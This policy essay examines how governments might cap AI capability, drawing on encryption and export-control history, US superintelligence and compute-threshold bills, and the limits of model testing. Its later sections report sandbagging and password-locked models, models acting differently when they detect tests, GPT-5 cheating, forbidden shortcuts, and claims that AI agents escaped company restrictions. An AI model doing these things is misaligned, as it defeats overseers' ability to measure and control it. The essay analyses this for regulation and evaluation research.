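The cryptographers' case is also weaker for stored files than for conversations. By default, Apple already holds the keys to most data in iCloud, its online storage service. Customers who keep that setting accept some of the risks of escrow, and in return they can recover their data if they lose their devices. A law that only preserved this arrangement would not create a new store of keys.

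Technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in a 2018 essay that criminals would not simply change services once they learned of a scheme for police access (cited in Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

The evidence on how much the police lose without access is thin. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, which proved far too pessimistic. Blaze notes that American investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it never prevented them from getting the evidence. But this was before encrypted messaging apps became common, and the figures leave out wiretaps the police didn't request because they expected them to be useless.

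The 1998 report deliberately omits the benefits to the police and puts the burden on supporters of escrow to show that those benefits exceed the costs. It makes a strong case that escrow for all communications would be dangerous, but a much narrower scheme could still be worth its risks.

### Britain's order to Apple

The British government is now testing a narrower demand. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the home secretary to give a company a "technical capability notice", which requires it to maintain the ability to help with investigations. Apple received one about Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud feature that keeps the keys to backups, photos and other files only on the user's devices, so Apple cannot decrypt those files even under a court order.

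Apple responded in February 2025 by withdrawing the feature for new British users. Apple says that it has never built a backdoor or master key and never will. Martin judges that the withdrawal effectively satisfied the notice, because Apple holds the keys to accounts without the feature.

President Trump compared the demand to something you hear about in China, and his director of national intelligence ordered a legal review. The British government reportedly withdrew the first notice. Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, reports that the government then made a new demand limited to British users, which Apple is challenging in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals have brought a separate challenge.

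The government told the tribunal that even confirming the notice's existence would damage national security. Apple and the campaigners replied that the public already knew about it (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). In their judgment of November 19, 2026, the judges agreed that confirmation would do no such damage. They inferred that the government had authorised the briefings behind some of the newspaper reports, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). They kept the notice's contents secret and did not decide whether it was lawful. The parties are aiming for a hearing on its lawfulness in the first half of 2027.

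As of November 21, new British users still could not turn the feature on, although Apple offered it elsewhere. Existing British users would eventually have to turn it off, but Apple had not set a deadline.

The Clinton administration had to persuade people to buy a special telephone. Britain did not, because Apple could use its own software to change what millions of people were offered. A determined British user can still encrypt files with another program before uploading them, so the restriction mainly affects people who use whatever their phone provides. The 40-bit export limit worked in much the same way.

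### Limits that lasted, and limits that did not

Some built-in limits have lasted for decades with little controversy. Ordinary satellite-navigation receivers stop giving a position if they move too fast or fly too high. American export rules treated a receiver as a munition if it worked above 60,000 feet and at 1,000 knots or more, because it might guide a missile, so manufacturers programmed civilian receivers to cut out. Some receivers cut out when either limit is passed, which makes them fail on slow high-altitude balloons, and hobbyists have learned which models to avoid. The rules have since changed, but many receivers still stop at about 500 metres a second (roughly 1,000 knots).

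The cut-off mostly keeps the cheapest and most convenient parts out of missiles. But programmers have published free receiver software without the cut-off, and a government with a missile programme could presumably build its own unrestricted hardware.

Many colour copiers will not copy banknotes. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, worked out that a copier was detecting a pattern of five small circles, which appears on the notes of many countries. Adobe added a different detection method to its Photoshop image editor in 2003. A group of central banks keeps the details of that method secret and supplies it to software companies, which adopt it voluntarily. Photoshop users soon found ways around it, and the free editor GIMP doesn't include it. The limit has lasted anyway, though it is hard to say how many forgeries it prevents, since most people never try to make one.

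The limit on civilian GPS accuracy was less successful. The US military deliberately added errors to the signals, which left civilian positions accurate to only about 100 metres. Users could not alter the satellites, but a station at a known location could measure the error and broadcast a correction to every suitable receiver nearby. The US Coast Guard ran a network of these stations, so one part of the government was correcting errors that another had added. During the 1991 Gulf War the military turned the errors off because many of its own troops were using civilian receivers. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000, and in 2007 the government decided to buy future satellites without the ability to add the errors.

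DVD copy protection failed within a few years. Film studios encrypted their discs with a 40-bit cipher, and each licensed manufacturer received keys for its players. In 1999 programmers extracted a key from a software player in which it was poorly hidden. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, released DeCSS, a program that could decrypt discs. The studios could stop new discs from working with the exposed key but could not change the discs they had already sold. Cryptographers soon found the cipher so weak that a home computer could recover a disc's key in seconds.

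| Limit | Who applied it | Did ordinary users want the blocked function? | Where it sat | Did one workaround help many people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver speed and altitude | Receiver manufacturers | Rarely | Software inside the receiver | It could, but few needed it |
| Banknote detection | Copier makers and some software firms | Rarely | Copiers and image software | Yes, but few needed it |
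| Blurred GPS | The US government | Yes | Satellites | Yes, one station served a whole area |
| DVD protection | Film studios and player makers | Yes | Discs, players and software | Yes, one program opened most discs |

Having few makers helps a limit last, because a government can negotiate with all of them, but the blurring of GPS ended even though GPS had only one operator. Secure hardware was not enough either, since the blurring ended without anyone tampering with the satellites. Banknote detection survived even though it ran in software that users could get around. What ordinary users wanted seems to have mattered most in these cases. When many people want a blocked function, someone has a reason to do the difficult work of restoring it, and everyone else can copy the result.

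Hardware still makes that result harder to copy. Blaze observed in 1994 that people quickly found ways around the controls on cable television boxes, mobile phones and copy-protected software, even those with moderate safeguards. He expected software modifications to spread especially easily, since one expert could write them and people with little skill could install them. A modified chip has to reach each user separately, which partly explains the interest in building limits into AI chips.

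Four cases with known outcomes cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that narrow AI ceilings will be easier to maintain than broad ones. Few customers want help making a nerve agent, whereas a ceiling on general ability would remove much of what they pay for. Either kind of ceiling is hardest to maintain on an open-weight model, because the model is software and one person who removes the limit can publish the altered weights for everyone. Even if few people want the most dangerous abilities, one malicious user with an altered copy could still cause serious harm.

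## Writing a capability limit into law

Lawmakers can limit what an AI system can do, how quickly AI systems improve, or how much computing power is used to train them. Bills before Congress at the end of 2026 include all three approaches, and none has become law. A limit on ability addresses the danger directly but needs a definition that nobody has agreed on. A limit on training compute is almost as easy to state as a 40-bit limit on encryption keys, but compute becomes a less accurate guide to ability as training methods improve.

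### Limits on ability

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) contains the plainest capability ceiling of these bills. When Sanders and Casar announced it on September 3, 2026, their summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill they introduced on September 23 seems to set a higher bar. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) likewise uses "exceeds" instead of "match or exceed". A second part of the definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

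An AI that did most office work exactly as well as a competent employee would fall under the September 3 wording but perhaps not the later one. Neither version specifies which humans to compare it with. A system might beat the average adult at chemistry, law and translation but lose to a specialist in each. The outcome also depends on how a regulator divides up the domains. A strong mathematical model would reach "most" much sooner if the list counted every branch of mathematics separately than if mathematics were a single entry.

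The bill also bans systems that fall well short of superintelligence. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. They include the capacity to:

- automate AI research and development, or greatly accelerate it
- circumvent restrictions to hack into computers
- give "uplift" (added help) to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
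- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, also names subverting shutdown commands as one ability the sponsors wanted to ban.

It is illegal for anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the six, including inside their own company. The ban on possession could reach someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, and the ban on funding could reach an investor. Without the ban on internal deployment, a company might build a forbidden system and use it only for its own research. Sanders and Casar set a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison for individuals and what they call the "corporate death penalty" for companies. They compare these with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

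Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, objects that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. His best evidence comes from the sponsors, who said when announcing the bill that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. He also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Schlangen writes that people could argue over whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

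A court could read the first characteristic more narrowly, as the capacity to automate the whole process of AI research without people. Many current models would then be legal under that characteristic. But this reading is harder to defend given the sponsors' own description of today's models, and it would not narrow the other characteristics on the list. A poker program that bluffs has some capacity to deceive humans, and much ordinary software modifies its own functions when it installs an update. The phrase "could lead to" sets no minimum probability or time limit. These gaps are risky in a criminal law, particularly one that, as Schlangen notes, punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

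The sponsors may not consider it a mistake to cover existing models. Their announcement said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. In the OpenAI case, more than 1,000 agents had coordinated to break the company's restrictions, which it took nearly two weeks to notice. All three had earlier promised to pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and Sanders and Casar argue that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. Casar told reporters that relying on voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry."

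There is also a good reason to ban precursors in general. A system that can do AI research by itself might help produce a much stronger successor before a regulator has finished testing it. A law that applied only to finished superintelligence could therefore take effect too late to be enforced. This supports banning some abilities early but doesn't settle how much of each ability to allow. Casar also said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. A ban on even a slight capacity to deceive would be hard to reconcile with those statements. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

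In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" covering only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might attract Republican support. It would avoid the problem with poker programs, but its drafters would have little existing text to work from, because the September bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

A workable definition would need to specify the task, the level of success, the help available to the system and the people it is compared with. For weapons uplift, the law might list the stages of the work that count and set how much more often novices must succeed with the model than without it for the limit to apply. Novices in both groups would need the same time and the same access to other sources. Developers could then at least know what a test must measure. But a more exact law would reveal more about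 which steps in building a weapon are hard. Congress could leave those details to a classified annex or a regulator, though that would make the rule less public.

### Limits on the speed of improvement

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would give new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, CAISI could require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their leading models gain abilities, or on the resources used to develop them. The draft does not set a maximum level of ability. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think these powers together would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

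Sanders and Casar have the same worry about automated research, but their bill depends on what a model can do. An oversight requirement is easier to write as a rule because it only has to describe how a company runs its laboratory. A company could meet that requirement while owning a model capable of replacing its researchers, as long as people kept reviewing the work.

The growth limit needs a unit of measurement. Test scores are a poor choice because a model that improves from 98% to 99% has halved its errors but gained only one point. METR has a more suitable measure, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model can complete on half its attempts. If CAISI allowed one doubling a year, a company whose best model could handle eight-hour tasks could build one for sixteen-hour tasks the next year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) offers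 another candidate, a single scale that combines many tests and still works when models get nearly full marks on the older ones.

CAISI would also have to choose the baseline for measuring each company's gains. If the baseline were the company's own previous model, a company that was behind might break the rule just by catching up with its competitors. If it were the best model in the industry, the rule would restrain only the leaders, and followers could use distillation to close the gap quickly. The second approach does more to slow the frontier, but leading companies would have the most reason to fight it.

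A growth limit is not strictly a capability ceiling, because one doubling a year still allows ability to multiply by about 1,000 over ten years. It would gain time, much as the encryption export rules did, and how much that helps depends on how governments and researchers use it.

The draft leaves officials to set and revise the numbers. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the proposal as "built to adapt as the technology changes" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs also calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", referring to states' ability to pass stronger laws rather than to limits on AI capability. Violators would face civil penalties. The government could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

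Two other bills would also set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, 2026, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards.

Both rely on independent organisations to check models, whereas the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Under a licensing law like MONITOR, the regulator would in effect set the limit through a series of decisions about particular models. It could respond to a danger Congress had not foreseen, but a developer might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model before learning that it could not be released.

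### Counting the arithmetic

Limits on training compute avoid the problem of defining ability. Besides its ban on superintelligence, the Sanders and Casar bill would pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Stan reports that the pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

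The European Union's AI Act uses the same number for a milder purpose. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may still build and sell the model, and can try to persuade the Commission that it does not pose systemic risk.

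American laws have generally used a threshold ten times higher. California's 2025 law defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the revoked 2023 executive order. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, also uses that figure, according to the bill-tracking site Quiver Quantitative. The laws in California, New York and Illinois attach duties to large training runs but do not prohibit them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

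Anyone who knows the size of a model and of its training data can estimate the count. The size is the number of parameters, which for this purpose means weights. The data is measured in tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. To process one token, a computer multiplies by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. In training, it must also work out how to adjust each weight, which takes about four more. This gives the usual estimate:

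training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly four times the European threshold but less than half the Californian one. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to take a model this size past 10²⁶ FLOP.

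A developer can calculate the number of training operations before training begins, so a regulator could refuse permission for the run in advance. This is a large advantage over a test of ability. Small developers also do not have to prove that their models are harmless, because they cannot afford 10²⁵ operations. Checking whether a company has reported its count honestly means inspecting chips and data centres.

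The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that state laws narrow the group further by using revenue to pick out "large" frontier developers. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would count a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million. The original FRONTIER Act, which the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes as requiring audits and transparency reports, grew out of one part of that draft. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford an audit, but it is a bad guide to danger because a well-funded new company may build a powerful model before it has sold anything.

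### What the count leaves out

DeepSeek-V3, the model from which the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1, shows that training compute is only loosely connected to capability. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model appeared five months after Llama 3.1 405B and, by DeepSeek's account, beat it on most tests with less than a tenth of the training compute. A ban on training above 10²⁵ FLOP would have blocked Llama 3.1 405B but allowed DeepSeek-V3.

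Distillation widens the gap. Suppose a developer takes a 32-billion-parameter model and trains it further on 1,000 worked answers from a stronger one. If each answer is 10,000 tokens long and the developer goes through the set five times, the extra training takes about 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the European threshold. California's law adds later training to the count for the original model, so a company cannot escape it by dividing one large run into stages. But the count omits the computing power used to train the stronger model that wrote the answers.

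New York's legislature tried to deal with this in 2025, when it passed a version of its RAISE Act that also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The rule would cover a competitor's serious attempt to copy a leading model, but not the small project described above, which would cost far less.

The count also excludes the computing power used to run a model after training. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a 1,000-token answer from a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations. If the developer has trained the model to reason at length and it writes 100,000 tokens before answering, the total is about 100 times higher. The answer may be much better, but the training count is the same in both cases. A company can also run thousands of copies of one model together on a large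 task, and a limit on training would not cover that use.

A specialised model, such as one trained only on biological data, may be dangerous in its field after far less training than a general-purpose model needs. The 2023 executive order therefore set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. But setting a threshold for each field would require expert judgement about what models in that field can do, which compute thresholds were supposed to avoid.

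For these reasons, a compute threshold works better as a way to choose which models to examine than as the limit itself. EU law uses its threshold roughly this way, since the Commission can also place a model below 10²⁵ FLOP in the systemic-risk group based on other evidence, such as test results or the number of users. A law that only forbids training above a set amount of compute includes no comparable review, and it gives developers a strong incentive to find methods that get more capability from the permitted amount.

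### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers were finding such methods long before any law encouraged them to. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 language model test results from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

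If the halving time is *h* months, a threshold of *C* operations buys, after *t* months, what *C* × 2^(*t*/*h*) operations bought at the start. At eight months, four years contain six halvings. A developer who stayed at 10²⁶ FLOP could then build what would have taken 64 times as much, or 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, when the law passed. The result depends heavily on the halving time:

| Halving time | What 10²⁶ FLOP is worth after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
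|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 8 months | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁶ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 5 months | 5.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 7.8 × 10²⁸ |

A halving time of eight months is probably too slow for 2026. Ho, Denain and colleagues, using their combined scale, found faster progress than the earlier study did, though their result is broadly consistent with it. METR's assessment of Anthropic also points to acceleration, but it can't be converted directly into a halving time because models improve through larger training runs as well as better methods. If AI is now doing part of the research that makes training more efficient, the five-month row may be the better guide. If the halving time fell to four months, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP after four years would match one of 4.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the start.

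But Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the historical gain in efficiency came from methods that help large models far more than small ones. Developers working at a modest scale may therefore have seen slower progress than the average suggests, and a compute limit is designed to keep developers at that scale. The estimates also rest mostly on how well models predict text or score on tests, and the compute needed for a dangerous ability such as designing a pathogen might fall at a different rate.

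Even a short delay before a law takes effect can leave its limit much too high. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force. Assuming an eight-month halving time, a limit that looked right when Congress voted would be almost five times too high on the first day. With a five-month halving time, it would be twelve times too high.

To keep the same capability out of reach for four years at the eight-month rate, lawmakers would have to lower the limit from 10²⁶ FLOP to about 1.6 × 10²⁴. That is less than half of what DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024, so the rule would by then apply to many more developers. Eventually the limit would have to be low enough to cover a single chip. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second can do about 3 × 10²² in a year. If the eight-month trend continued for a little less than eight years, one such chip could then reproduce the result of today's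 10²⁶ run in a year, even if chips did not improve. Trends rarely continue that neatly, and the work of Gundlach and colleagues gives reason to expect this one to slow at small scale. Still, a compute limit looks much more useful for a few years than for a few decades.

A limit on ability does not become outdated in this way. A system that can design a nerve agent exceeds the limit however few operations its training took. But enforcement still gets harder over time, because more developers become able to build such a system.

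Some laws already allow for revision. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new act of parliament, and the AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. California's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but the changes take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

The EU's law also defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This is a sensible way to decide who should face the strictest duties, because it always covers the leading developers. But it could not serve as a ceiling, because the limit would rise whenever a more capable model appeared.

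### The limit on computer speed

The United States has tried to maintain a numerical limit on computing power before. During the 1990s it restricted exports of fast computers, which foreign governments could use to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Officials rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). As with key length, an exporter could work out the number from the hardware specification.

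In 1991 the government treated a machine of 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. Within three years it had raised the threshold to 1,500. From January 1996 it sorted countries into tiers. In a tier that included China, Russia and India, civilian buyers could have machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual licence, and military buyers up to 2,000.

Ordinary computers soon reached the limit. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, by boasting that the government classed it as a weapon. That year the Clinton administration announced that it would raise the civilian limit to 12,300 MTOPS. It announced further increases to 28,000 in 2000 and 85,000 in January 2001, and a year later the Bush administration announced 190,000. The limit had grown 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months.

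Congress had made this harder in 1997 by requiring the president to wait 180 days before an increase took effect. Lawmakers wanted time to object, but at that rate of growth the new limit had lost almost a quarter of its relative value by the time it applied. A legislature that insists on approving every change to an AI threshold would face the same trade-off between oversight and speed.

The measure itself also became less useful, because it rated single machines and buyers could link many permitted ones into a cluster that did the work of a forbidden one. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a measure that gave more weight to the kinds of processor used in scientific supercomputers. An AI rule that counts the computation used to train one model has a similar gap, because a company can make many models, or many copies of one, work together.

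Like the 40-bit limit, the MTOPS limit became stricter in effect as computers got faster. Machines of 7,000 MTOPS became common, and manufacturers complained that they could not export ordinary products.

A fixed limit on training compute mostly becomes looser over time, because better algorithms let companies build more capable models with the same compute. Those companies have no reason to complain, so the regulator has to notice the change and propose a lower limit itself. By then, cheaper chips will have brought more companies up to the limit, and they will want it raised, as computer makers did with export limits on computers. Political pressure is therefore likely to raise the limit even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

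## Testing whether a model is under the limit

An official can read an encryption product's key length in its specification, but has to give an AI model tasks to find out what it can do. Completing a task without cheating shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers prompted it poorly, gave it too little time, or stopped trying too soon. Tests therefore establish the minimum a model can do, so they can't confirm that it is under a legal ceiling.

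### Getting a model to do its best

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can find a serious flaw in a large program. A plain request may get a poor answer, so they make a series of improvements, which together make up elicitation:

1. They rewrite the prompt to explain what a good answer looks like, and add worked examples.
2. They give the model tools, such as the means to run code and keep notes, and software that feeds the results back so that it can work in many steps.
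3. They let it try many times and keep the best attempt.
4. They raise its computing budget so that it can reason for longer.
5. They fine-tune it on similar tasks, which can bring out skills that prompts miss and stop it refusing.

These improvements can greatly change a score. In 2025 Yichen Huang and Lin Yang tried existing models on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. When testers picked the best of 32 answers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 31.6% of the marks and OpenAI's GPT-5 earned 38.1%. Huang and Yang then had each model repeatedly check and correct its own proofs, without changing its weights, and each solved five of the six problems. In early 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the budget for simulated attacks on computer networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance rose by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling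 off, and the extra budget required no skill from the person running the model.

Testers also have to choose which version of a product to test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable. Their predecessors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also shared their weights, yet Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) attributes the lower score to cyber safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. According to paddo, a filter had also been sending the hardest requests for Fable 5 to an older model in July, so outside testers were partly measuring that older model. The five-point gap is small, but it would be far wider on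 the biology tasks that Fable's safeguards are meant to block. A regulator who tested only Fable would learn little about what a thief could do with the weights.

Even a careful test of the less restricted version can leave it unclear whether a model is under the limit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and the higher threshold if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached only the lower threshold.

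Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 by having teams use it to write scientific reports, some of them on viruses that infect bacteria. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which suggests that the model is well short of replacing an expert. But graders thought that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, so some of the low marks may reflect poor tools. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model had not reached the higher threshold, but he asks what score would have shown that it had, which a legal ceiling would need to specify before the test began.

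A test can also be too easy to show that a model is under a limit. In November 2025 Hjalmar Wijk pointed out, in a thread that the forum user wunan reposted, that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored nearly full marks on all the company's tests of AI research ability, so those tests could no longer rule out that AI was about to speed up research dramatically.

### What a run of failures proves

If a model has the same chance *p* of succeeding at a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a value of *p* if it would produce a result this extreme less than 5% of the time. The highest value not ruled out solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

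| Failures in a row | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A model that fails a hundred attempts in a row could still have a success rate of 3%, and at that rate a user who made another hundred attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most where one success is enough to cause a disaster. It matters less for fraud or routine hacking, because a model that fails 97% of the time may be of little use to a criminal who has to check every result.

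In AISI's test of GPT-5.5 on a simulated network attack, the model succeeded once in ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, ten attempts would produce no successes about 35% of the time. A regulator might then have recorded that the model could not carry out the attack.

The calculation also makes many real tests look stronger than they are, because the attempts are seldom independent. If testers run ten tasks ten times each, the model may fail all ten attempts at a task for the same reason. The evidence about that kind of task in general may then be closer to ten independent failures than to a hundred.

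Running more attempts also improves the estimate only for the set-up testers used, and no statistical formula can account for a better method that nobody has tried yet. If testers had run the Olympiad problems thousands of times without self-checking, they would have got a very precise estimate of a score far below what the models could achieve.

### Models that score below their ability

AI companies now have a strong commercial reason to show how capable their models are. A ceiling would give a developer near the limit a reason to make its model look weaker in tests. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests for a similar reason. Between 2009 and 2015, it sold diesel cars with software that detected a test and fully applied the pollution controls only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

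In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained "password-locked" AI models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, so ordinary testing would miss their full ability. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover that ability without the password, and unlocking one skill could unlock others. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only mark the models' answers right or wrong, training on those marks still often worked.

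These experiments showed more about recovering hidden abilities than about detecting them. AISI studied detection in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025); "sandbagging" means deliberate underperformance. One team prepared several models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those. The exercise covered ten detection methods, but the second team could not reliably identify the underperforming models. Methods that relied only on a model's answers failed when the model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Further training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been underperforming, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding an ability.

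A regulator trying to find the most a model can do can fine-tune every model before testing it, without having to prove that anyone hid a capability. But outsiders can do this only if the developer lets them train the model. They also need correct demonstrations, which would be dangerous to write for a weapons task and may not exist for a task that no human can do.

A model might also underperform without anyone having trained it to. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on tests of more than 30 systems, found that models could sandbag when told to. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, says there was no evidence in late 2025 that they did so spontaneously. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using an AI system to review the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote out as it worked, which helped METR conclude that deliberate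 underperformance was unlikely. The review also found many cases of GPT-5 cheating. Cheating can make a score too high, so testers have to examine successes as well as failures.

### Knowing that it is a test

A model has to recognise a test before it can behave differently in one. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, a judging model found that Mythos treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The forum user cheema complains that the company published almost nothing on how much, or in which direction, the suspicion changed the model's behaviour (*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026).

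Two other studies help with that question, though neither tested Mythos 5.2. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to look good. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but a correct description of the test's purpose raised its score substantially and a wrong one lowered it substantially.

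In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, which it did in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The added line also revealed what the test was measuring, which may explain the apparent inconsistency with the OpenAI result. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

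All this evidence concerns conduct, such as whether a model obeys a restriction, and does not show that any model has hidden a dangerous ability. But Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, found that recent models are increasingly able to tell conduct tests from ability tests. They used AI agents to explore 19 conduct tests and 36 ability tests, and models often spotted the conduct tests because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. Such a model could in principle behave well in conduct tests and underperform in ability tests. This would be easier if a regulator relied on a standard published test.

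### Can growth be measured well enough to cap it?

The SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how fast a company's models improve, so they would need a way to measure that speed. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did it. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

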